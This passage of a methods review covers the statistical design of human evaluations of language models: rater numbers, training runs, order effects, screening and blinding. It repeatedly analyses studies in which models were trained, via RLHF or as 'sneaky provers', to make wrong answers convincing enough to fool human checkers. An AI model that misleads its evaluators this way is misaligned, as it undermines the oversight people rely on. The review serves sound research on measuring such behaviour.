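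Even 27 raters is probably too few. Judging by the published numbers, Sadab and Sakhawat appear to have treated all of the observed spread between the eight averages as real. The averages have a standard deviation of about 0.12 points, but disagreement between three raters would be expected to produce about 0.15 on its own. The true differences could be close to zero, in which case no realistic number of raters would produce a reliable ranking.

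Three raters can be enough to rank individual responses consistently. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, trained raters scored whether language learners' responses suited the situation. Their scores ranked the responses with a reliability of 0.69 for one rater and 0.87 for the average of three. This reliability has no rater-by-model term, so it can't be used to decide how many raters a comparison of models needs.

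### Choosing the number of raters

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if a real one of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With many raters, 80% power requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, and with ten raters slightly more.

In the design with ten raters and a standard error of 6.0 points, the difference would need to be at least 17 points for the study to detect it reliably. Researchers who treated the judgments as independent would expect to detect a difference of 9 points. With so few raters, they would have only about a 30% chance of finding a true difference of that size. If they did find it, they would tend to overstate it, because an estimate has to reach roughly 12 points to be significant.

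With the same variances, three raters would leave a standard error of at least 8.2 points, however many questions they judged. A t-test with three raters requires a difference more than four times the standard error, so the observed difference would have to be about 35 points to be significant. With ten raters, the standard error would be at least 4.5 points, and the difference would have to be about 10 points.

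Suppose researchers want 80% power to detect a difference of 10 points, which requires a standard error of about 3.6 points. If each output gets one judgment, they could use 25 raters and 1,000 questions, with each rater making 80 judgments, or 63 raters and 500 questions, with each rater making about 16. The larger group needs half as many judgments in total, so it may be cheaper if recruiting is easy. Specialists are harder to recruit, and a study with only ten doctors may be able to detect only large effects.

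These calculations need estimates of the variances, which usually come from a pilot study or earlier research, and a small pilot can give misleading ones. Kim warns that if a pilot overestimates how well an automatic judge predicts human judgments, the study will collect too few human reviews. A pilot with three raters also gives a poor estimate of rater-by-model variation. It is safer to repeat the calculation with a variance two or three times as large and check whether the study would still be useful.

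Part of the question-by-model variation comes from chance differences between a model's outputs to the same question. Miller shows how to reduce this in automatic tests by having the model answer each question several times. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions from near 0 to near 1. A second answer to each question reduces the variance of the model's score by a third, and more answers can bring the total reduction up to two thirds. In a human study with several judgments per question, researchers could give each rater a different output from the same model for that question, which would take no extra rater time.

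Power calculations are much less informative after a study than before it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared machine-written and human-written labels for concepts inside a language model. The researchers then simulated the study using the difference they had observed and found power above 99% with about 20 fully rated concepts. The simulation sensibly accounted for the grouping of related judgments. But if a calculation assumes that the observed difference is the true one, a large difference will always appear easy to detect. A calculation based on the smallest difference worth knowing about would be more useful.

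### How many ratings per question?

Several recent studies have found that each question needs many more raters than the usual three to five. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) used seven sets of human ratings to simulate two models, one whose answers followed the same distribution as people's ratings and one whose answers deviated slightly from it. They varied the numbers of questions and ratings to see when a test could tell the two models apart. For many common measures, five to ten ratings per question were not enough. When the total number of ratings was fixed, it was sometimes best to use fewer questions with as many as 100 ratings each.

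A follow-up by the same group used five datasets. It concluded that researchers generally need more than ten raters per question, but that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if they divide them well, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. Many questions with a few ratings each work best if only the majority verdict matters, while capturing the whole range of opinion calls for fewer questions with many more ratings each.

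Both studies treated the ratings of different questions as independent, although the same person usually rates many questions. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. One of their datasets contains 350 conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. They resampled these ratings in two ways, either drawing raters separately for each conversation or drawing one group of raters and using it for every conversation.

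Using the same raters throughout made differences harder to detect. When 30% of the weaker model's answers were random, 5,000 ratings gave a p-value for accuracy of 0.019 with separate draws and 0.045 with the same raters. When 20% were random, 25,000 ratings were enough to detect the difference with separate draws, but 50,000 were not with the same raters. In a dataset of social media comments, where the same people rated batches of 20, allowing for the batches raised the number of ratings needed in the 30% case from 500 to 2,500.

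The number of raters can also change whether a model passes a test. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether a language model can replace human raters. The test normally uses three ratings per question, but the paper also tried up to ten on six datasets where people often disagreed. In six cases, a model failed with three ratings and passed with ten. All six cases were borderline, so three ratings were enough where the result was clear.

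These numbers do not apply directly to studies like Wen and colleagues'. The simulations score models against people's ratings. When people disagree, one or two ratings per question describe that standard poorly, so extra ratings of the same question are valuable. When a gold label already marks each output as correct or incorrect, the aim is to measure how often people misjudge the outputs. By the variance formula, for a fixed number of raters and judgments, variance is then lowest with as many questions as possible and one judgment per output. A few outputs still need two or more judgments if the researchers want to measure agreement or separate question-by-model variation from the residual. Both kinds of study need more raters.

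### More raters cannot replace more training runs

All of these calculations concern two particular models. For a claim about the training method, the training run is also a unit of replication, like the rater and the question, so a study with one trained model has a sample of one training run.

Suppose the effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the comparison has a standard error of 6.0 points. The standard error for the claim about the method is then √(6.0² + 8²), or 10 points. Going from ten raters to 40 reduces it only to 9.2 points, and even an unlimited number of raters and questions would leave it at 8. Training four models and dividing the same judgments between them would reduce it to roughly √(6.0² + 8²/4), or 7.2 points. A study with a single run can't estimate the variation between runs, because it has no other run to compare.

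Three runs are still very few. The three effects in *Why2Speak* differed in direction, and they average +0.029, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to +0.26.

Wen and colleagues trained one model for each of their three comparisons, as far as their paper shows. The false positive rates rose by similar amounts (24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points). The average rise is 22 points, with an interval from 14 to 30 if these are treated as three independent runs of one method. But only the programming run was clearly separate. The two reading models came from the same starting model, and neither of their reward models could see the story, so they might share a fault.

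The attempt to repeat the reading experiment shows how much luck in training could matter. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna and colleagues reported that their trained models nearly always answered A in some runs and B in others. The starting model favoured B. If the right answers were evenly split between A and B, the starting model and a trained model that settled on B would both be wrong on about 43% of questions, compared with about 7% if the trained model settled on A. The same training method could therefore produce very different sets of questions that both models get wrong, and perhaps different false positive rates.

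Extra runs can be expensive. With the full stories included, each of Chandna and colleagues' runs needed about eight A100 graphics processors for three days, and they could do only one run at a time. The human study need not cost much more, though, because the researchers can spread the same number of judgments over several trained models.

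## What goes wrong when raters are screened and reused?

Recruiting raters is expensive, so researchers usually have each person judge dozens or hundreds of outputs, including some from every model being compared. Having each rater judge every model also makes the comparison more precise, because the rater's general leniency cancels out.

Having the same raters judge both models can greatly reduce the number of raters needed. In the earlier design with ten raters, 100 questions and 500 judgments per model, the standard error was 6.0 points. Suppose that raters' general error rates also vary, with a standard deviation of 14 points. This variation cancels if the same ten people judge both models, but with a separate group of ten for each model, the standard error rises to 8.7 points. Getting it back to 6.0 would take 30 people per model, or 60 in total instead of ten.

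Training takes time too. Wen and colleagues had 65 people judge ten practice outputs each before choosing the 45 who took part. If everyone used the full time allowed, this would take about 56 hours, compared with the 150 hours they report for the human study.

### How raters change during a study

A reused rater may improve with practice, get tired, remember a question, or judge an output against earlier ones. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) studied 908 people who each labelled up to 50 tweets. People were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive, although the tweets came in random order. Fatigue may be the reason, but everyone who labelled a given batch saw it in the same order, so the data can't separate the possible causes.

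These effects are small. If a study showed 25 outputs from model A and then 25 from model B, a drift of this size would create a false difference of about 1.4 or 2.3 points, far too little to explain the rises of 18 to 24 points in Wen and colleagues' study. Raters who work for weeks may change more. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and the raters' agreement fell most steeply in the late batches. This looks like fatigue, but runs can also lengthen because one label is more common in a batch. With three labels in random order, runs average 1.5 if all are equally common and 1.8 if one makes up 60%.

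A rater's judgment of an output can also depend on the output just before it. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, reanalysed several sets of crowdworkers' judgments. In two yes-or-no tasks, answering "yes" lowered the odds of a "yes" on the next item among the more accurate workers, by about 16% in one task and 43% in the other, after adjusting for the correct answers. People may expect the answers to alternate more than they do. When workers scored translations, the effect was the opposite, and a translation scored 0.18 standard deviations lower after a poor translation than after a good one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced this difference only to 0.12, because all 15 had seen the translations in the same order.

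Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each rater, which turns the bias into noise that more raters can average out. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a method for judging several translations at once, shuffles the documents and lets raters go back and change earlier scores. Correcting the scores afterward would be difficult because the direction of the bias varies. One rater in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they gave lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts, the opposite of the pattern with translations.

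Raters also learn how often to expect a mistake. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants supervised an AI system through tasks with planted errors. Each participant also did one trial without an error so that they wouldn't expect one every time.

Raters' memory of a question is a problem even when the order of the models' answers is random. Suppose raters accept 40% of the starting model's wrong outputs and 60% of the trained model's, but only half as many when they have already judged the other model's answer to the same question. If each rater sees both answers, with each order equally common, the rates average 30% and 45%, so the measured difference shrinks from 20 points to 15.

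Wen and colleagues avoided this by never giving a rater the same question twice. But QuALITY has several questions about each story, so a rater could still have searched a story they had already read. Kirchner and colleagues describe no such rule for their main study. With about 200 solutions per rater and, say, 900 problems, random assignment would give each rater about 20 pairs in which both solutions are to the same problem.

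People who have solved a problem also find it easier to grade someone else's answer. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), participants both solved problems and graded solutions, so the researchers divided 60 problems into four sets and drew each person's four tasks from different sets. Half the participants solved first and half graded first.

Repeated items are useful for measuring a rater's consistency. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), one person judged 160 pairs of outputs plus some unannounced repeats. On the repeats, the rater gave the same score 54.2% of the time and a score within one point 86.1% of the time. Remembering earlier scores would tend to raise these figures, so the rater's real consistency may be lower.

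### When practice and training round coincide

Kirchner and colleagues' pilot study is the clearest case of an order problem. Its ten raters saw the training rounds in order over a month, so they had the most practice, and perhaps the least patience, when they reached the latest solutions. The pilot therefore measures only the combined effect of changes in the solutions and changes in the raters on accuracy from round to round, and can't separate the two.

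Raters' accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds. If it fell by 3 points per round, for example, the mistakes could have become harder to catch, lowering accuracy by 3 points. Harder mistakes could also have lowered it by 5 points while practice raised it by 2, or the mistakes could have become no harder while the raters got tired. The flat result for the prover trained only to convince is just as ambiguous, because practice could have hidden a decline.

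More raters would not have helped, because E is part of every rater's trend. A paired test on raters would only make the combined trend look more certain.

Having five of the ten raters work through the rounds in reverse order would have removed most of the problem. Their change per training round would be L − E instead of L + E. If experience adds about the same amount at each step, the average of the two groups' changes is L and half the difference is E. Reversing the order requires all the models to exist before the judging starts. Researchers who collect judgments as they finish each model end up with the pilot's design.

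Random assignment in the main study spread the effects of learning and fatigue evenly over the versions, on average, and the four-hour cap kept them small. The researchers also didn't tell raters whether their verdicts were right, which removed one way to learn.

Wen and colleagues' programming raters worked for longer, seven or eight hours each if they shared the total of about 76 hours equally. The paper doesn't report whether each rater saw the two models' programs in mixed order. If the starting model's programs came first, fatigue could explain part of the rise in errors. However, the raters put slightly more effort into the trained model's programs, and tired raters would probably put in less.

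### A counterbalanced layout

With few raters, random order can leave one model with more of the late positions by bad luck. Counterbalancing prevents this by fixing the order in advance so that each model gets its share of every position. The usual tool is a Latin square, a grid in which each entry appears once in every row and once in every column. This layout combines two such squares, one for three models and one for three sets of questions:

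| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Model A, set 1 | Model B, set 2 | Model C, set 3 |
| Group 2 | Model B, set 3 | Model C, set 1 | Model A, set 2 |
| Group 3 | Model C, set 2 | Model A, set 3 | Model B, set 1 |

Every group of raters judges every model, no rater sees a question twice, and each model appears once in each session and once with each question set. If raters' accuracy rises by 5 points per session, every model's average gains the same 5 points. A hard question set or a lenient group also affects all three models' averages equally.

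The layout does not remove carry-over, which is the effect of one model on how raters judge the next. Model B comes immediately after model A in groups 1 and 3, but never immediately after model C. Suppose A's mistakes are so obvious that raters relax afterwards, and the share of the next model's wrong outputs they accept rises by 6 percentage points. B's average false positive rate then rises by 4 percentage points, although B itself has not changed.

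Adding the three reversed orders gives a Williams design, in which each model follows every other model equally often. In *Ptolemy* (2026), twelve people tried three interfaces for data analysis, with two people in each of the six possible orders. In the earlier example, this design would make A's influence add 2 points each to B and C. The comparison between B and C would be fair, but A would still look 2 points less convincing than it should beside them, because A never follows itself. Counterbalancing cancels carry-over completely only when all the models have the same effect on the next one.

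A long break between sessions may let carry-over effects wear off. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 68 people did a task with and without AI help, half in each order, with 28 days between sessions. A test for carry-over gave a p-value of 0.554, but this is weak evidence against it, since the analysis included only 51 people and might have missed a moderate effect. The break also gave people time to drop out, and 17 never came back. If those who struggled were more likely to stay away, the results describe the people who found the task manageable. Comparing the two groups on their first session alone is a useful check in such studies, because no earlier session could have influenced the results and no one has yet dropped out between sessions.

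Using separate raters for each model prevents carry-over entirely but reduces precision by the amount calculated above. It may also be closer to ordinary use, because every rater in a mixed study has model A's mistakes fresh in mind, unlike someone who only ever uses model B.

### Who is left after screening

Wen and colleagues dropped ten of the 45 people hired for the reading questions because their accuracy was very low, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. They also dropped ten of the 20 people hired to evaluate the programs. Some of these raters had cheated, for example by submitting what looked like ChatGPT's answers. Others were careless, for example by writing tests in the wrong input format and then marking the program as wrong.

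Studies have good reason to remove raters who don't do the task. If 20% of raters click at random, a real difference of 20 points shrinks to 16, and the study needs about 56% more judgments to detect it as reliably. Raters who ask ChatGPT for a verdict submit its judgment instead of their own. Careless raters also seem more prone to order effects. In the translation data, the previous score had about six times as much influence on workers who failed the quality checks as on the good ones.

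Removing people for blind agreement is harder to justify, because the study was meant to measure how often people accept a model's wrong answers. Some people who agree with everything are lazy, but others may have read the arguments and believed them. Removing both groups leaves only people who can resist a model's arguments at least some of the time.

Screening could have made the measured rise either too large or too small. The 35 reading raters who stayed accepted 41% of wrong outputs from the starting model and 65% from the model with task-specific training, a rise of 24 points. If the other ten would have accepted 95% from both models, the rates for all 45 people would be 53% and 72%, a rise of 19 points. If they would have accepted 50% from the starting model and 95% from the trained one, the rise would be 29 points. In both cases, the rates for all 45 people would be higher than the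 published ones.

Wen and colleagues also don't say which model wrote the practice arguments. If the starting model wrote them, the screening favoured people who were good at catching that model's mistakes, which would exaggerate the rise. Ten practice questions also measure a rater's accuracy only roughly. With a pass mark of five, 17% of raters with a true accuracy of 60% would fail, and 62% of people who guessed would pass. Wen and colleagues also read the raters' written reasons, which presumably made the screening more accurate.

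Losing half of the programming raters to screening matters more because the result was already borderline. If the ten who left had shown no average difference between the models and the same spread as the others, the 14.4-point rise would halve and the p-value would rise from 0.049 to about 0.14. This doesn't justify keeping raters who cheated, but the published result covers only students who passed the screening, whereas Wen and colleagues warn about feedback from "untrained, anonymous users" who may spend a minute on an answer.

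Kirchner and colleagues excluded four raters after the judging, based on their accuracy, which was also the study's outcome. Late exclusions are risky because researchers can see how each possible exclusion rule changes the result. The effect here must be small, though. If the remaining raters were right 80% of the time and the excluded four were guessing, including them would lower the average to about 78%.

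Screening works better with items that test raters' attention but not their susceptibility to the models in the study. In the data that Mathur and colleagues used, each batch of 100 translations included ten deliberately damaged copies and ten human translations. A careful worker should score the damaged copies lower than the originals. A study of persuasive models could include an argument so absurd that anyone who reads it will reject it.

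Researchers can also keep a doubtful rater and report the results with and without that person, so that readers can judge whether the exclusion matters. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared pairs of stories of about 500 words each, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The researchers kept one suspiciously fast rater and reported that removing that person would change the overall win rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 points.

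### The same raters at several stages

Sometimes the same people help to build a test and then provide the human score on it. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created a test called CORE-100 from 100 pairs of everyday scenarios. In one version of each scenario, an unstated fact, such as a couch being too heavy to carry, rules out the tempting choice. In the other, a small edit removes the obstacle, such as changing the couch to a lamp. The score is the share of cautious choices when the obstacle is there minus the share when it isn't, so a model that is always cautious scores zero.

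Five people from a pool of 22 judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the right choice for each version and it passed some other checks. They then used the same ratings to calculate a human score of 0.867. Only one of the ten models they tested scored higher, at 0.876.

The selection rule guarantees a human score of at least 0.6, whatever other people would choose, because it requires at least 80% agreement among raters on both versions of every scenario. Suppose people in general make the expected choice 90% of the time on every version, which gives a true score of 0.80. By chance, some versions will get only three agreeing raters out of five, and the rule discards those scenarios. The remaining ratings will show about 93% agreement and a score of 0.86, very close to the published one. Four of the ten models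 would beat a human score of 0.80, but only one beats the published score.

Li and colleagues call their human score "optimistic" and suggest having different people rate the finished test. Five ratings for each version would take only 1,000 judgments. This problem doesn't affect the comparisons between models, which do not use the human score.

The same pool of raters also judged three rounds of candidate scenarios, including revised versions of 40 they had judged before. The human score on the accepted scenarios rose from 0.80 in the first round to 0.95 in the second and 0.93 in the third. Better scenarios, practice and memory could all have contributed, but the order of the rounds makes it impossible to separate their effects, as in Kirchner and colleagues' pilot. Memory of particular scenarios probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since only three of the 35 scenarios in the last round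 were rewrites of ones the raters had already seen.

Reuse can also cause problems when the same person rates a model's training data and then evaluates the model. One rater in the earlier emoji study gave an extra 0.33 points for each additional emoji. A model trained on that person's scores could learn to add two emojis and gain 0.66 points when the same person judged it again, but it would gain nothing from the rater who had no preference for emojis.

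Wen and colleagues based their programming reward on a pilot with people they call "our subjects". If the same students then judged the final programs, the experiment shows that a model trained to pass certain people's checks can fool those same people. Programmers who test with large numbers or unusual inputs might catch more of its mistakes. The reading comparisons are stronger here because the judgments behind both reward models came from other sources. The false positive rate in those comparisons still rose by about 24 points.

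## Does hiding the model's name blind the raters?

Raters are blinded only if they can't work out which model produced an output. Researchers usually remove the models' names and call the study blinded, but an output's length, formatting, tone or recurring phrases can still give the model away. Raters who judge dozens of outputs from the same few models have time to learn each model's style.

In Wen and colleagues' study, only the starting model's arguments sometimes switched sides halfway through, so an observant rater could have sorted some of the unlabelled outputs into two groups. Sorting biases the comparison only if the rater also believes something about the groups, such as that one comes from a newer model, and lets that belief affect the verdict. The raters had little reason to hold such beliefs about two small models with no public reputation, but someone comparing ChatGPT with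 Claude may well already have an opinion of both.

### How far expectations move ratings

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) deliberately gave some of its 162 participants false expectations. Each participant was assigned one of six models, three from the GPT family and three from the Claude family. Before using it, they saw a page introducing a model from the same family, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of participants, the page described the model they were about to use. Another third read about a better model, and the rest about a weaker one. All participants then used their assigned model to produce an image, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms.

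Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its usefulness and ease of use at 4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.96 for those who had read the unflattering one. For intelligence, the ratings were 5.46 and 4.79 out of 7. Cohen's d (the difference divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings) was 0.43 for usefulness and ease of use and 0.66 for intelligence. After the three tasks, both groups' ratings had moved towards the model's real performance, and the gap between them had narrowed but not closed.

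The gap after use matters most for a human study but is harder to interpret. Because a top model can't be oversold and a bottom one can't be undersold, people who read flattering descriptions had weaker models on average. If better models get better ratings, this would shrink the gap and make the description's effect look smaller than it is. However, the main text gives effect sizes only for the gap before use, so the paper's conclusion that such ratings measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself" is stronger than its evidence. Participants also rated the model as a whole, and expectations might matter less when people judge whether one program works.

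The description had no significant effect on the quality of what people produced, as scored by GPT-5. But the published coefficient and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.8 standard deviations for the difference in scores between the flattering and unflattering descriptions, so the effect could still be sizeable.

Other experiments have changed the label on a text but not the text itself. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, collected 16,200 judgments from crowdworkers who compared human-written and AI-written texts. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, had 556 people compare passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one story in 99 styles, with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. The table gives the share of choices that went to the human text. The first three rows come from Zhu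 and colleagues and the last from Haverals and Martin.

| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting for readability | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive writing | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |
| Literary styles | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% |

Swapping the labels moved preferences by 32 to 37 points in the first three tasks and by 13.7 points in the last. Haverals and Martin seem to have calculated their confidence intervals as if all 2,780 choices were independent, although each person made five. The result holds anyway, because even if each person's five choices were perfectly correlated, the standard error of the 13.7-point shift would be only about 5 points. But their human label also named Queneau, so some of the shift may reflect respect for a published author.

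These experiments compare humans with AI, and people may care less about which chatbot wrote a text than about whether a human or an AI did. Automatic judges, at least, do respond to model names. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51% when the labels were false.

### Can people recognise a model?

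People are often bad at telling AI writing from human writing. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) found that participants identified the source of personal profiles with only 50–52% accuracy, even when they could earn money for being right. But they agreed with one another slightly more than chance, because they shared mistaken ideas, such as that warm language must be human. Such mistakes can bias a comparison of models. If raters assume the warmer of two chatbots is more advanced, they may all favour it without knowing which model it is.

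People did better in a debate experiment, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), where they correctly identified about 75% of AI opponents. But they also mistook about 50% of human opponents for AI, so their average accuracy was roughly 62%.

There seems to be little evidence on whether people can tell one model from another, but programs can do it well. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on outputs from five chatbots, and it identified the source of new outputs 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With four sizes of the same model, its accuracy fell to 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. It was 96.8% accurate at telling a model's outputs before it was trained to follow instructions from those after, which is the closest of these tests to a study of training.

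Newer language models can often tell which company's model wrote a text without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed five models stories, news articles and opinion pieces and asked who wrote each, without giving them a list of candidates. The three best detectors named the right company at least 97% of the time for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but at most 35% of the time for other companies' texts. The best of them identified the exact model only 10.7% of the time.

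The detectors' explanations mention cues that a person could also learn. The detectors associated GPT models with hedged claims and no comma before the last "and" in a list, Claude with dry wit and spaces around dashes, and Gemini with clichés and stacked adjectives. A rater could also paste an output into a chatbot and ask which company's model wrote it.

A model is harder to recognize when the task leaves less room for style. In *Beyond Via* (2026), classifiers tried to identify which model had polished a scientific abstract. They were right about 80–90% of the time with two models and 60% with four.

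A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how well raters can recognize models. Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on 10,000 labeled outputs per model, far more than any rater reads, and raters aren't told which model wrote each output. With only ten training examples, the classifier's accuracy fell to 40.3% for four models. But raters who use chatbots every day may already have a lot of practice recognizing them.

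Hiding the names may make very little difference to automatic judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including answers they had written, and tended to favour their own even without names. Showing the names on 200 of the questions slightly reduced this preference, by 0.094 rank positions. The judges may have favoured their own writing style without recognising the answers as theirs.

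### A classifier as a measuring tool

Kirchner and colleagues ran a test that other researchers could use to check how recognisable their models' outputs are. The helpful prover's solutions were mostly right and the sneaky prover's mostly wrong, so the verifier could separate right from wrong just by recognising which prover wrote each solution. To see how easy the provers were to tell apart, the researchers trained a very small classifier, a discriminator, to do it. They trained a new one for every 400 steps of the provers' training.

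The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well the discriminator tells the two provers apart. If the discriminator scores one randomly chosen solution from each prover, the AUC is the probability that it gives the sneaky prover's solution the higher "sneaky" score. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. By the end of the first round of training, the AUC was close to 1, but it stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. When the reward put more weight on correctness, the two provers remained easy to tell apart.

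Like the verifier, a human rater could reject a model's outputs without finding a mistake if those outputs are usually wrong and have a recognisable style. This could partly explain why raters in Kirchner and colleagues' pilot study became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Early solutions may have been easy to reject because they looked odd, and later ones harder because they looked normal. The evidence for this is weak, because the pilot mixed the sneaky solutions with those of the prover trained only to convince, and the discriminator never compared those two.

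For a human study, researchers could train a classifier to tell the two models' outputs apart on some questions and test it on others. They should compare correct outputs only with correct ones and incorrect outputs only with incorrect ones, because otherwise the classifier may detect correctness instead of style. An AUC near 0.5 would suggest that the outputs contain few clues to which model wrote them, but only if the classifier is good. On texts from four models without instruction training, Sun and colleagues got 66% accuracy with an older classifier and 87% with their best one. A high AUC shows that the outputs contain clues, but raters may not notice them.

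### Raters who collected the answers themselves

In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 participants each put 62 questions to ten AI systems through the systems' own websites. They each saved their 620 answers without identifying information, then rated how faithful each answer was to an expert's reference answer. The paper describes these ratings as blinded because the rating spreadsheet concealed the models' names.

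The study hid the models' names from participants who had already seen every answer next to its model's name. They had pasted the same question into ten different websites and could compare the results. They were also unusually familiar with chatbots, since 36 of the 47 used them 40 to 65 times a week. Nobody could remember 620 answers in detail, but a participant might remember that one system always used headings or that another cited websites. In the 82 cases where a system refused to answer, the participant recorded the refusal and gave it the lowest rating, so those ratings weren't blind. The paper's description of its blinding doesn't mention testing whether the blinding worked.

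The participants' ratings agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.84, but this isn't evidence that the blinding worked, because people who recognise the same model and share an opinion of it will also agree.

Raters' expectations probably don't explain the main result. Claude and Gemini averaged about 3 out of 5, and the other eight systems about 1.8 or 1.9. That gap of more than a point is several times larger than the one Morabito and colleagues produced with their descriptions, which was 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Gemini also did as badly as most of the others on questions about professional knowledge, which would be strange if raters were just rewarding its reputation. Expectations could more easily explain the smaller differences in the study.

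Because every participant collected fresh answers, the results didn't depend on one lucky or unlucky output per question. The researchers could have kept this advantage by having one group collect the answers and another rate them.

### Who else should not know

The people who run a study also have expectations, often stronger than the raters'. Someone who assigns outputs by hand might give the new model's work to the more lenient raters. A program that assigns outputs at random easily avoids this.

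People who write gold labels can do more damage. If they know which model wrote a borderline answer, they may mark it correct because they favour that model, which changes the set of wrong outputs used to calculate the false positive rate. Answer keys and program tests avoid this problem. Aledhari and colleagues kept the experts who wrote their reference answers from knowing which models were in the study.

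Whoever excludes raters should also not know how each exclusion would affect the comparison. For example, Morabito and colleagues removed and replaced ten participants who had done too little or ignored the task. They decided whom to remove before analysing the outcomes and without knowing which kind of description each person had read.

The analyst has to make decisions such as whether "unsure" counts as a rejection. A colleague can replace the models' names with codes until the analyst has made these decisions. The codes won't help much if one model is obviously more accurate, so it's better for the analyst to write down the rules before seeing any data.

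### Asking raters to guess

The simplest test of blinding is to ask raters which model they think wrote each output and compare their answers with chance. In their comparison without labels, Zhu and colleagues similarly asked people to guess which of two texts was human. People were right about 50% of the time for rewriting and persuasive writing, and 56.9% for summaries. The summary result is almost six standard errors above chance if the 1,800 guesses are independent. Some people could apparently recognise the human summaries, although Zhu and colleagues concluded that people couldn't tell the texts apart.

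People's guesses were also related to their preferences. This might be because Zhu and colleagues asked for the guess first. Someone who has just decided that a human wrote a text may like it more. Researchers should ask for guesses after the last rating, so that the question can't affect the ratings.

Researchers should also report the guesses for each model separately, since an overall figure can hide raters who always give the same answer. Accuracy well below chance is also a warning, because it means raters can tell the models apart but swap their names. A small test can easily miss a problem. If raters get 50 of 100 guesses right, the 95% confidence interval runs from 40% to 60%, even if the guesses are independent.

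If a rater's own guess has the same effect as a printed label, recognizing the model shifts preferences by roughly (p − 0.5) × D, where p is the share of guesses that are correct and D is the difference in preference between true and swapped labels. For the summaries, this is 0.069 × 37.3, or 2.6 points. If 75% of guesses were correct, it would be about 9 points. A guess is probably less convincing than a printed label, so the real shifts may be smaller.

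It can be very misleading to split the results by guess and check whether the preference disappears among raters who guessed wrong. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of outputs. For each pair, they choose the better output and then guess which one came from the newer model, B.

| | Guess is right | Guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rater prefers B | 70 | 0 |
| Rater prefers A | 0 | 30 |

Raters' preferences match their guesses exactly, which is a serious problem if the guesses influenced the ratings. Raters may have recognised B's style in 70 pairs and always chosen the output they believed was newer. However, the table would be exactly the same if B's output really was better in 70 pairs and raters assumed that the better output came from the newer model. In that case the guesses didn't influence the ratings, and the study is fine.

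The split is still worth reporting, but it can't settle the matter alone. Raters' reasons can help, since "it always uses long dashes" suggests recognition and "it got the answer right" does not. A separate group could guess the source of equally good outputs, such as pairs of correct answers, where quality gives fewer clues. The strongest test is to vary raters' expectations at random, for example by telling half of them that A is the newer model and half that B is. If the ratings hardly differ between the two groups, it matters little whether raters recognised the models.

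### Should researchers remove the style?

Making all the outputs look alike does little to hide which model wrote them. When Sun and colleagues asked four models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, their classifier's accuracy at identifying the model fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking for plain text without lists or bold type lowered it to 91.4%. Even when another model reworded the outputs, accuracy stayed above 90%.

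Removing style can also remove what the study is meant to measure. In Wen and colleagues' study, training seems to have made wrong answers more convincing partly by making the arguments more consistent. If researchers rewrote every argument in the same clear style, they could remove this effect and wrongly conclude that training was harmless. The style of Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover was also part of the result.

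What to remove from the answers depends on what the study is trying to estimate. A study of how people respond to a model in ordinary use should keep everything the model writes, including its length and formatting. It should still remove logos, distinctive fonts and statements such as "I'm Claude", unless it is also measuring the effect of the brand. If the claim is only about the facts in an answer, putting all the answers in a common format is easier to justify.

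To measure how much style matters, researchers can show some raters the original outputs and others a plain version. If raters prefer model B 60% of the time in the original format and 53% in plain text, formatting accounts for about seven points of that preference. Removing bold type and headings is fairly safe. Having a model reword the outputs is riskier because it may correct a mistake or add one, so researchers would have to check every gold label again.

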